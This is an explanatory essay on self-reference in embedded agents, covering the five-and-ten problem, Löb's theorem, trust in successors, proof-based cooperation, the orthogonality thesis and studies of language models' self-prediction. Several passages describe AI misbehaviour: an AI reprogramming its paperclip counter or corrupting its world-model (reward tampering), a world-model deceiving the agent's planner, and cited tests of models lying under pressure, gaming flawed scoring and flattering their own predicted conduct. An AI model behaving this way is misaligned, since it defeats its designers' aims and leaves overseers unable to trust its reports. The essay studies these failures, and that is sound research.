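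An infra-Bayesian agent might put the chance between 40% and 90%, and plan for 40%. It gives up a single best estimate and any benefit it could have gained by betting on an outcome better than the worst case. In return, it gets guarantees that hold even though much of its world, including the planning program, remains undescribed. But it still has to work out the worst case, which can be a hard calculation, and the theory doesn't specify what it should believe while it is still calculating.

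A robot with a coarse self-model could use its records to predict when it will finish planning. They might show, for instance, that it finished before noon on nine mornings out of ten. This method takes little enough computation for a real machine, but it is less accurate when the details left out of the model matter, and the robot may have no warning that they do. For example, if an engineer changed the planning program overnight, the earlier records could be misleading.

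An agent can combine these approaches, for example by using ranges instead of exact probabilities in a coarse self-model. A robot with enough time could also use logical induction to improve its estimates of what its own program will do. But a logical inductor's guarantees depend on running the full market indefinitely, so they don't apply to a faster approximation that considers only a few traders.

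## Reasoning about one's own choices and successors

An agent that accurately predicts its own behaviour may make worse choices as a result. If Emmy is certain that she will turn left, she can't use the usual Bayesian method to work out what turning right would lead to, because the calculation would require dividing zero by zero.

An agent that reasons by proof can't usefully predict the results of an action it can prove it won't take. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent can prove that it won't turn right, it can prove both "if I turn right, I will get a million dollars" and "if I turn right, I will get nothing". Its choice may then depend on which of these it happens to prove first.

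### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill. The agent, A, and its universe, U, are shown below and can refer to each other using the same trick as quines.

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A():
    for a long time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
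        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The agent takes the five only if it finds a proof that the five pays more. If the search is long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though its payoff is exactly the amount it takes.

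The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system proves $\Box P\to P$, where $\Box P$ means "$P$ is provable in the system", then it also proves $P$. So the system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" only for sentences that it can prove anyway.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose the system proves $\Box P\to P$, and add "P is false" as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that the original one does not prove P. That amounts to a proof of its own consistency, because adding "P is false" causes a contradiction only if the original system proves P. So by Gödel's result the enlarged system is inconsistent, which means the original system proves P.

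Now let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof of P. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. The universe therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can follow this reasoning, since it can refer to the code of both programs, and it proves $\Box P\to P$.
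6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the \$5.

Because the search has a time limit, step 2 holds only if the proof is short enough. A full treatment needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, such as the one in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

### Why a valid proof leads to a bad decision

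The proof is valid and P is true, but the agent mistakenly treats P as information about what it would get by acting differently. "If A() = 10 then U() = 10" is also true, and follows directly from the universe's code. P and this sentence can both be true only because the agent never takes the ten.

Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. The agent takes the five because it has proved that the ten pays nothing, and it could prove this only because it takes the five. Checking the proof again won't reveal the error, since every step is correct. Experience won't reveal it either, because the agent never takes the ten.

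People can make equally strange predictions without being harmed by them. Someone who knows that she will take the ten might think that she would take the five only if she were blind. This belief is odd, but it gives her a reason not to take the five, so she takes the ten.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making ten the default and five the response to a proof. A more even-handed agent could look for any proofs about the payoffs, shortest first, and take the better bill. In this universe it would take the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. But if the universe were a much more complicated program that always gave the same results, the genuine proof would be long, while the spurious one would be hardly any longer than before.

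The problem arose in work on updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing it. The post describes an agent that receives a proof that some action is best, checks it, and takes that action if the proof is valid. A malicious supplier can control this agent with a spurious proof, because it will pass every check.

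In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out which search orders are dangerous. The agent has an oracle that answers whether a sentence is provable. For each bill, it tests the possible payoffs one at a time and records the first that provably follows from taking that bill. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff, or the ten in a tie.

Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that this agent takes the five exactly when the first payoff it tests for the ten is below \$5 and below the first payoff it tests for the five. For example, it takes the five if it first tests \$0 for the ten and \$5 for the five, but takes the ten if it first tests \$10 for both. The agent can go wrong in this way only if it knows a good deal about its own search.

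### Taking any action one can rule out

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action.

If the formal system proves only truths, the agent will never find a proof that it doesn't take some action, because it would respond by taking that action and make the proved statement false. This also rules out the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem that taking the ten pays nothing. The universe's code implies that taking the ten pays \$10, so the spurious proof would amount to a proof that the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent would respond by taking it.

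Testing the highest possible payoff first for every action has the same effect. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this kind, no other search order guarantees the best result for all possible payoffs.

The objection is that the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. Benson-Tilsen adds that it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to carry over to probabilities. In one framework for probabilistic reasoning about logic, the obvious version of the rule may give the neglected action only an infinitesimal probability.

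The guarantee also assumes that the agent can prove what each action actually yields. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe where this assumption fails. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 would yield 10.

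Suppose the agent did take action 1. It must have found such a proof, and Peano arithmetic could also verify that the agent took action 1. Peano arithmetic would therefore prove that the payoff is 10, and so prove its own consistency. It can do that only if it is inconsistent, so the payoff would be 0. This is a valid proof that action 1 yields 0, so the agent settles for 5, although action 1 would have yielded 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe. Playing chicken doesn't help, because the agent can't prove that it will avoid action 1, which would also amount to proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

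### Acting at random now and then

A real agent is never completely certain of what it will do, because its hardware can fail. Giving every action at least a small probability removes the division by zero, but Demski and Garrabrant explain why the results may still be useless. Suppose an agent almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to be a disaster, because it would be malfunctioning at the time. If that is its only reason for going left, it has made much the same mistake as the agent that takes the five.

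A better method, called epsilon-exploration, is for the agent to try each action at random on a small fraction of occasions and learn what each one leads to. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

But an action can have different consequences when the agent takes it unpredictably. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft, so an agent that explores by occasionally stealing could learn that stealing is worthwhile. Exploration measures only the value of a single theft, but the choice that matters is the agent's policy, and an agent with a policy of stealing would never get the job.

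### Evaluating a substitute

A third approach avoids the agent's predictions about itself. Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent could consider other programs in its place and work out how much each would receive. A program that always takes the ten gets \$10, and one that always takes the five gets \$5. The agent assumes nothing about its own choice, so it can't derive absurd conclusions from a false assumption about that choice.

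This works if someone has marked the agent's place in the universe, as the programmer did in the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant argue that most of the work is in dividing the universe into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent". An embedded agent has to find the hole on its own, and there may be more than one. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent that replaces only itself leaves its copy unchanged and concludes that it should defect. Benson-Tilsen studies the riskier method because it is closer to the reasoning of an agent that can recognise copies of itself by logical deduction.

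### Why an agent can't certify its successor

An agent that can improve itself has to decide whether to trust the agent it will become. Usually it can't predict exactly what a more capable successor will do, so it needs a general reason to trust it. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a drive through a new city, where the driver chooses a route but leaves the details to her future self.

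*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent that has a safe default action for every situation, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component can suggest a different action, along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default.

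A person looking at this design can see that it never does worse than its default. Either the agent takes the default, or it has a proof that its action is at least as good, and what the formal system proves is true. Now suppose the suggested action is to rewrite the agent as a slightly faster one with the same design and the same formal system. To approve the change, the agent has to repeat the person's argument inside that system. It therefore needs to prove, for the relevant sentences $\varphi$,

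$$\Box\varphi\to\varphi,$$

that is, "if my successor proves that an action is good enough, then it is good enough".

By Löb's theorem, a proof system can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" only if it already proves $\varphi$. If it accepted this principle for every sentence, including "0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1. So to approve a successor that uses the same system, an agent would have to prove in advance that every action the successor might consider is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst possible choice. Under this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, the agent can't approve even an obviously harmless rewrite of itself, because it can't justify trusting its own proof system.

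Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself whenever it proves that the rewrite is beneficial, has the same problem. Fallenstein and Soares also find that the machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than leaving itself alone, which it must do before rewriting itself. This is because it can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. With an inconsistent proof system, the unmodified machine could "prove" that any action is good, and might by luck choose the best one.

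These results apply to agents that insist on formal proof, and no practical agent would insist on it for everything. Fallenstein and Soares concede that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but argue that it is a natural tool for checking source code when an agent needs to be very confident about what its successor will do.

### Putting a task off forever

Simply letting the agent trust its successor leads to the opposite failure. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button eventually and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same position at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have a good argument that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step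 and never presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. At each step, the agent relies on its successor's judgement and has no other grounds for believing that the button will be pressed. An agent that works in standard set theory avoids the paradox because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that waiting is safe, so it presses the button by default. A remedy that gives the agent more trust in its successors therefore has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

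### Partial solutions

One remedy uses a series of formal systems. Let $T_0$ be standard set theory, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. The seventh successor uses $T_0$ and can't approve another in this way.

Fallenstein instead found an infinite ascending series of systems, each of which trusts the next. The trust covers only statements that a checkable condition holds at every moment, such as "up to time $t$, the AI has not destroyed the world". With a suitable measure of utility, an agent can use this series to approve rewrites indefinitely. The trust doesn't cover "someone will eventually press the button", so the agent can't use it to justify procrastinating.

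The forum post *escaping the loebian obstacle* proposes that the agent believe in the soundness of its logic without deriving that belief from the logic. It could then accept a proof from anyone. A reply points out that the logic and the belief together form a new system, which can prove that the old one is sound but not that it is sound itself, so the same obstacle recurs. One could answer that the agent's basic reasoning need not be a logical system, but then there must be some other reason to trust it.

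Another approach is to use agents that reason probabilistically. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But probabilities aren't enough on their own, since Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system runs into the procrastination paradox in almost its original form.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Armstrong's observation to give conditions under which an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The paper calls this property tiling, because it repeats over time as tiles repeat across a floor. The proof is easy for an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. It requires only that an agent's rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. But such an agent never has to trust a later decision, because it has already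 made them all.

A more realistic agent chooses each response only when the response is needed, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice when it makes the second. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability $g$ to its other choice being green, then pressing green has an expected value of $10g$ dollars and pressing red $5(1-g)$. It therefore presses red whenever $g$ is below 1/3, although it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

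Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the agent expects no failures of this kind. They also assume that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation, and that the agent knows the rule by which it will choose but not necessarily the choice. Finally, they assume that the agent can estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. They acknowledge that this assumption is rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

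*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an online note with no named author, claims to weaken this assumption. If the agent underestimates its future choices by at most $\varepsilon$, then no self-modification can look better than the alternatives by more than $\varepsilon$. This bound follows easily because the 2025 proof uses the assumption only once. The note also claims that the error averages out to zero as the agent learns, but the argument for this is much longer and still needs independent checking.

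*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a system can't fully certify its successor, and settles for approximate trust over a bounded period. It also notes that, by Rice's theorem, no general algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. An agent that overcame the Löbian obstacle might therefore still be unable to judge many of the rewrites available to it.

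### Programs that cooperate by proof

The reasoning that costs the agent \$5 can also help agents cooperate. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. One simple program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit it, the programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* points out that this is fragile, since adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code makes the other defect.

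*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) uses proofs to make cooperation between programs more robust. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

Let C be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If C is provable, then each program can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and C is true. The system therefore proves $\Box C\to C$, and by Löb's theorem it proves C. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so adding a comment to one program's code doesn't change the result.

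FairBot's rule alone would also allow both programs to find no proof and defect, because C is self-fulfilling, like the forecasts about the bank. Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection because it guarantees that a proof of C exists. P in the five-and-ten problem is self-fulfilling in the same way, so whether the loop helps depends on what the designer makes the agent do when it finds the proof.

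FairBot can't be exploited as long as its proof system proves only truths, because it then cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. With payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, a player facing FairBot gets at most 3 by cooperating and at most 1 by defecting. So if both players use FairBot, neither can gain by switching to another program. Causal decision theorists need not object to this argument, though they do object in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because here a player's choice of program causally affects what the opponent does.

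A program that has to stop can search only for proofs up to some length $k$. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses one such program, DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other when $k$ is large enough. This follows from a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which avoids an endless series of proofs about each other's proofs that no proof of limited length could contain. The paper also puts the theory into a form that a computer can check.

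Programs can also cooperate by simulation. One such program cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what it does. If two of them meet and $\varepsilon$ is 10%, the chain of simulations lasts ten runs on average. It ends when one program cooperates outright, and each program before it in the chain copies that choice. But a program that always defects can exploit this one 10% of the time. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program and a proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other, even though FairBot reasons about its opponent instead of running it.

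Full access to an opponent's code is rare, so Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs given more information could sustain more cooperation.

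## Whether the circularity limits intelligence or goals

An agent that takes \$5 when it could have had \$10 does worse because of how it reasons about itself. One might conclude that self-reference limits how intelligent an embedded agent can be. Others have concluded that it limits which goals a very intelligent agent can have, or that it limits only what theorists can say about such agents. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

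### A proposed exception to the orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent agent could want only paperclips. Bostrom claimed only that such combinations are possible in principle, not that they are likely. A stronger version adds that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing the goal.

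Stuart Armstrong restated the orthogonality thesis with two exceptions, for goals too complex to be feasible and goals that refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. The forum post arguing that self-reference breaks the thesis extends the second exception to any goal that refers to even a component of the agent's intelligence. Its author accepts the thesis for an AI that plays chess, because the AI is not on the board, but not for an AI that tries to improve the physical world, because that AI is part of the world.

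The post describes an AI with a world-model, a value function that scores possible states of the world, and a search function that looks for actions leading to high scores. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To change the world according to its value function, the AI needs an accurate world-model.
2. The world-model is part of the physical world, so the AI's actions can alter it.
3. A powerful search function may find that the easiest way to a high score is to corrupt the world-model, so that the world appears to be as the value function requires. This is a form of wireheading, in which an agent takes over the measure of its success instead of achieving what the measure was for.
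4. An AI with a corrupted world-model breaks down.
5. A powerful AI must therefore value keeping its world-model intact, whatever else it values.

One commenter asked whether an agent with this limitation would still want to build a separate optimizer of unbounded intelligence. The author replied that the circularity would remain. If the new optimizer's goal was to do what the original agent would ideally want, it would have to represent both itself and the original agent.

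The commenter granted that any optimizer inside a world involves some circularity, but thought this was "mostly about avoiding mindcrime and such". To the commenter, the circularity didn't seem to limit the level of intelligence, so it didn't threaten the orthogonality thesis. The author denied having claimed any limit on intelligence. The post's claim was that only some values are viable once an AI that optimizes the world becomes intelligent enough.

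This answer is fair, because the thesis is about combinations of intelligence and goals. If some goals were impossible above a certain level of intelligence, the thesis would be false even if intelligence had no limit. The commenter's reply therefore doesn't refute the post, and the argument depends on whether its premises are true.

### Whether an agent must value its own world-model

The first premise is true only in a weak sense. A commenter on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* cites Conant and Ashby's theorem that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", and infers that an agent will act suboptimally unless its model matches the world exactly. But according to the explanation of the theorem that the commenter quotes, the agent's behaviour only has to vary reliably with the obstacles it faces. The short program that presses a switch whenever the lamp is off meets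 this condition without any description of the room or of itself. An AI with wider aims needs a much better model, but only of the things that affect those aims.

The second premise holds for every embedded agent, but whether the third holds depends on what the value function scores. Suppose an AI can either run a paperclip factory or reprogram the machine that counts its paperclips.

| | Real paperclips | Count displayed |
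|---|---|---|
| Run the factory | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reprogram the counter | 0 | 1,000,000 |

If the value function scores the number displayed on a paperclip counter, a sufficiently capable AI will reprogram the counter. One commenter pointed out that this is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, because the AI has done exactly what its value function specifies. Its designer wanted paperclips but gave it the goal of a high displayed count.

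If the value function scores plans by how many real paperclips the AI's *current* world-model predicts, the AI will run the factory. It evaluates each plan before carrying it out, while the model is still accurate, and the model predicts that reprogramming the counter will produce no paperclips. The AI would reject a plan to corrupt its own world-model for the same reason.

The same commenter suspected that even this value function might be missing something. For example, the AI's model will change as it learns, and its goal has to keep referring to real paperclips even when the model represents them differently. This is a serious problem for anyone building such an AI. It counts against the stronger version of the thesis, which says that creating an agent with a given goal involves no extra difficulty, but not against the claim that such an agent could exist.

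The conclusion also doesn't follow if the agent can protect its world-model as a means to something else, as several commenters argued. Suppose the AI makes 100 paperclips a day, and could make 50 more by melting down the computer that holds its world-model. If it has ten days left, it will keep the computer, because it would lose up to 1,000 paperclips by melting it down. On the last evening, when it has no other way to make more, it will melt the computer down, whereas an AI that valued the model for its own sake might keep it.

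The commenter who mentioned mindcrime made the same point about agents in general, arguing that an agent that cares only about outcomes would destroy any part of itself, including its world-model, if that looked like a good idea. The original post concedes something similar in a footnote, which says that an AI about to die has no reason to keep its world-model. This fits an agent that protects its model as a means to its goals much better than one that must value the model whatever else it wants.

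One commenter pointed out that this reply leaves a gap, because an agent needs a world-model before it can work out that a better one would be useful. But this concerns how the agent gets started, and a designer or a training process can supply the first model.

### A world-model that deceives the rest of the agent

The post also describes a conflict in the other direction. The process that updates the world-model is an optimizer, because it adjusts the model to reduce prediction error. The author argues that if this process were much more capable than the search function, it could feed the search function false predictions that led the search function to make the world match them. The author suggests that designers could use this effect by putting the values they want into the world-model instead of the value function.

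A commenter objected that such a world-model would have to be a complete agent. Suppose the world-model invents a danger on the left to make the AI turn right. To choose a lie that works, it needs an accurate model of the world, a model of how the search function will react, and a way to compare possible lies. The AI would then consist of two smaller AIs, and the same argument would apply to each. The commenter added that the design would waste computation on imaginary dangers.

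This is a good objection to the idea that every powerful world-model will deceive its agent. But a predictor can influence outcomes without being a complete agent. As with Predict-O-Matic, how developers train a world-model would largely determine whether it learns to steer the search function, regardless of which part is more intelligent.

Another commenter asked how the argument applies to present-day AI systems, in which nobody has identified separate parts for modeling the world and pursuing goals. If a single set of weights does both jobs, it may make no sense to say that one part is smarter than the other. The system could still corrupt the information it relies on, but designers could not prevent this by balancing the abilities of two parts.

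These objections don't refute Armstrong's narrower exception. An AI whose only goal is that no accurate model of the world should exist would need an accurate model to find and destroy all the others, and then it would have reason to destroy its own. It could combine high intelligence with this goal only until it succeeded. The conflict comes from what the goal is about, since an AI with a goal about paperclips is also part of the world but faces no such conflict.

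### Why good approximations might be enough

Demski and Garrabrant claim instead that self-reference is an obstacle to a *theory* of rational agency. They accept that an agent can be both embedded and intelligent, since people are. But there is no account of how an agent in Emmy's position should reason, including how it should evaluate an action it knows it won't take.

The exchange about the orthogonality thesis ended on the subject of decision theory. The commenter thought one should first ask what decision theory an embedded agent ought to follow, and then design the agent accordingly. The author thought decision theory takes the hardest part for granted, because it relies on Bayesian probability, which has no good account of what a belief is in a physical agent. The commenter agreed that Bayesian probability is best avoided where possible, but replied that some decision theory already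 does without it, as with the programs that cooperate by searching for proofs.

Others doubt that the missing theory matters much. In another forum discussion, a commenter argued that real agents can't model anything perfectly, so failing to model themselves perfectly is no special problem. They use abstractions that are accurate enough and don't take too much computation. People think about themselves, and sometimes about how they think about themselves, but they soon stop. They can also use a summary, such as "If I keep modelling my own self-modelling, I will never finish and I will starve."

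The commenter thought a rough self-model would be enough even for an AI that wanted to improve itself. It could discover how to run systems of its kind with a thousandth of the computation, and it could identify the part of itself that encodes its desires and take care to preserve it. Neither task requires it to follow a long series of models inside models. On this view, researchers should study how agents find useful abstractions in general, and give up on theories of perfect agents that don't apply to agents smaller than their worlds.

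The post's author largely agreed that finding good abstractions was probably the important question, but suspected there were better arguments for the other side than those in the post.

This deflationary argument explains why a lack of room and computation has not prevented people from being intelligent. It works less well for the other difficulties. A rough prediction, such as whether the surveyor will choose east or west, can defeat itself just as an exact one can. The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the \$5 because of a valid proof, so a more accurate self-model would not help it.

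Demski and Garrabrant want a theory for Emmy that is more than an approximation to Alexei's, because a weaker version of AIXI would still evaluate its actions as if they came from outside the world.

The deflationary argument doesn't explain how an agent with a coarse self-model can tell which details it can safely leave out. When a reader of another post asked why an agent couldn't use a low-resolution "Approximate Self", someone replied that the agent would then have to reason approximately about the results of its own computations, which is a problem of logical uncertainty. A deflationist can reply that people and trained systems manage this case by case. That is a reasonable answer for someone building a capable agent, but it gives no way to predict when a given self-model will fail.

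### Whether an ideal theory is possible at all

Another commenter on *Embedded World-Models* has a stronger doubt. Let $S$ be the set of strategies that agents could carry out in practice. Theories of ideal rationality often recommend a rule $R$ that uses the agent's observations to find the best strategy in $S$, or an average of strategies weighted by their performance, and then follows it. $R$ can compete with the best strategy in $S$ because it can draw on all of them. But carrying out $R$ usually takes more resources than any strategy in $S$ can use, so

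$$R\notin S.$$

In Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, $S$ is limited to what a program can compute, while $R$ is uncomputable. In logical induction, the traders run in polynomial time, while the algorithm that combines them can take longer.

Any agent that someone builds is a single member of $S$. If averaging several models or preferring simple ones is useful, a practical agent can do some of this inside its own program. The ideal theory then describes only the further advantage of doing it on a scale that no practical agent can reach. The commenter concludes that such a theory can't guide embedded agents, and that one that could would be "a very different sort of thing".

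The commenter also rejects the idea that good agents approximate the ideal. A skilled chess player might make much the same moves as someone who consulted every possible chess player and weighted their advice by past results. But the skilled player isn't consulting anyone, so that procedure doesn't explain how the player finds good moves.

One reply also used chess, as an example of an impossible ideal that led to a practical method. The theoretically optimal method is to examine every possible continuation to the end of the game, which no computer can do. But a program that searches a limited number of moves ahead and then judges each position with a simple formula plays quite well.

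The doubter answered that there are many ways to approach the same ideal, and that the ideal doesn't explain why some work better than others. The number π is a good illustration, because different infinite series add up to it:

$$4-\frac43+\frac45-\frac47+\cdots=\pi=3+\frac{4}{2\cdot3\cdot4}-\frac{4}{4\cdot5\cdot6}+\frac{4}{6\cdot7\cdot8}-\cdots$$

After ten terms, the series on the left gives about 3.042 and the series on the right gives about 3.1418. Both full series equal π exactly, so their shared limit can't explain why one shortened sum is about 400 times as accurate as the other. Similarly, finding out whether a limited version of AIXI would perform well requires studying that version.

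This is a strong reason not to treat AIXI or logical induction as a design for a real agent, but it doesn't apply to every theory of embedded agents. With a reflective oracle, the class of policies includes the learner's own, so $R$ does belong to $S$, but nobody can build anything in that class. Some guarantees also hold for ordinary programs. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the programs that search for proofs of limited length can cooperate with one another. These results cover narrow problems, but they show that it is possible to prove something useful about agents with realistic limits.

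### How well language models predict their own behaviour

The deflationary argument implies that a system can be highly capable with only a rough model of itself. Researchers can test this on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by asking a model how it would behave and then measuring what it does. They can also test for privileged access, meaning that a model predicts its own behavior better than an outsider with the same information could.

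In *Looking Inward*, Long, Perez and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict properties of its own responses and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, and it remained accurate after they deliberately changed its behaviour.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result without such training. It asked models, for example, to name the fifth word of a response they hadn't yet written. The models couldn't write out any reasoning first, so they couldn't draft the response. They answered between 38% and 60% of such questions correctly. Over the whole set of tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, by a margin that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

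A model could have this advantage without observing its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the finding that models predict other models better when those models resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. It concludes that models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that these experiments don't show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

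*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two other kinds of experiment. In the first, a model predicts labels that researchers computed from its internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well, so the task doesn't require access to those states. In the second, researchers add a pattern that represents some concept to a model's internal state, and the model has to report whether this happened. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four models often reported that someone had altered their internal state in these trials too. They may have noticed something unusual without being able to tell what had caused it.

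The most extensive negative evidence concerns general tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models on nine sets of tasks that examined, among other things, whether the models give up a correct answer when a user objects, exploit flaws in how a task is scored, or lie under pressure. They measured how often each model did this in different conditions and compared the results with several kinds of prediction. In the table below, a correlation of 1 means the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means there was no such relationship.

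| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself, given its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
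| Other models, asked about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models' predictions seem to reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave, with little information about how each model differs from other assistants. On tasks where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation also favored themselves, predicting a rate about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger, more advanced models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

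These results are compatible with the positive ones because predicting a single response is different from knowing a general tendency. When Blandfort and Pawar trained a Llama model on 30,000 questions about its individual responses, its accuracy on new questions of that kind rose from 46% to 74%. The correlation between how it described its general tendencies and how it behaved rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

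The researchers also trained models on records of the models' own tendencies. The training improved the models' predictions, but it also changed the behaviour that the records described. A forecaster faces the same circularity when announcing a forecast affects the outcome. A record stays correct only if training on it leaves the behaviour unchanged, which would be a fixed point. One round of training changed Llama's behaviour about five times as much as that of a Gemma model, which came close to a fixed point.

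Blandfort and Pawar warn that a trained model's predictions about itself may partly describe the model it used to be. Their figures show this for a Qwen model, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for its old behaviour. In both cases the loop makes self-knowledge harder to measure but doesn't prevent the model from learning.

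### Mistakes about what would change an answer

To evaluate an action, an agent needs to know how changes in its circumstances would affect what it does. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested this by asking models whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem. Adding a short misleading statement to the prompt changed GPT-5.5's answer to 622 in nine trials out of ten and Gemini's in all ten. When shown both versions of the prompt, each model predicted that its answer would stay the same.

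A high score on such questions can be misleading, because a model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases can score 95% by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better each model did than such a rule. The models showed some skill, but far less than was possible. Further training improved it in three model families, but the gains did not consistently suggest privileged access.

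This training used records of what each model did before the training began. Zeng and colleagues thought this was reasonable because the training changed the models only slightly, so the records would stay roughly correct. They were assuming that the models were already close to a fixed point.

Poor self-knowledge can make a system less effective. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid \$1 for success and cost \$1 for failure. Each model could complete about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but every model overestimated its chances. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1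 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no profit.

Newer models have since replaced these. The losses don't show that circularity limits intelligence, because a model's estimate of its chances doesn't change whether it can write the program. A wrong estimate is therefore an ordinary mistake about a fixed fact.

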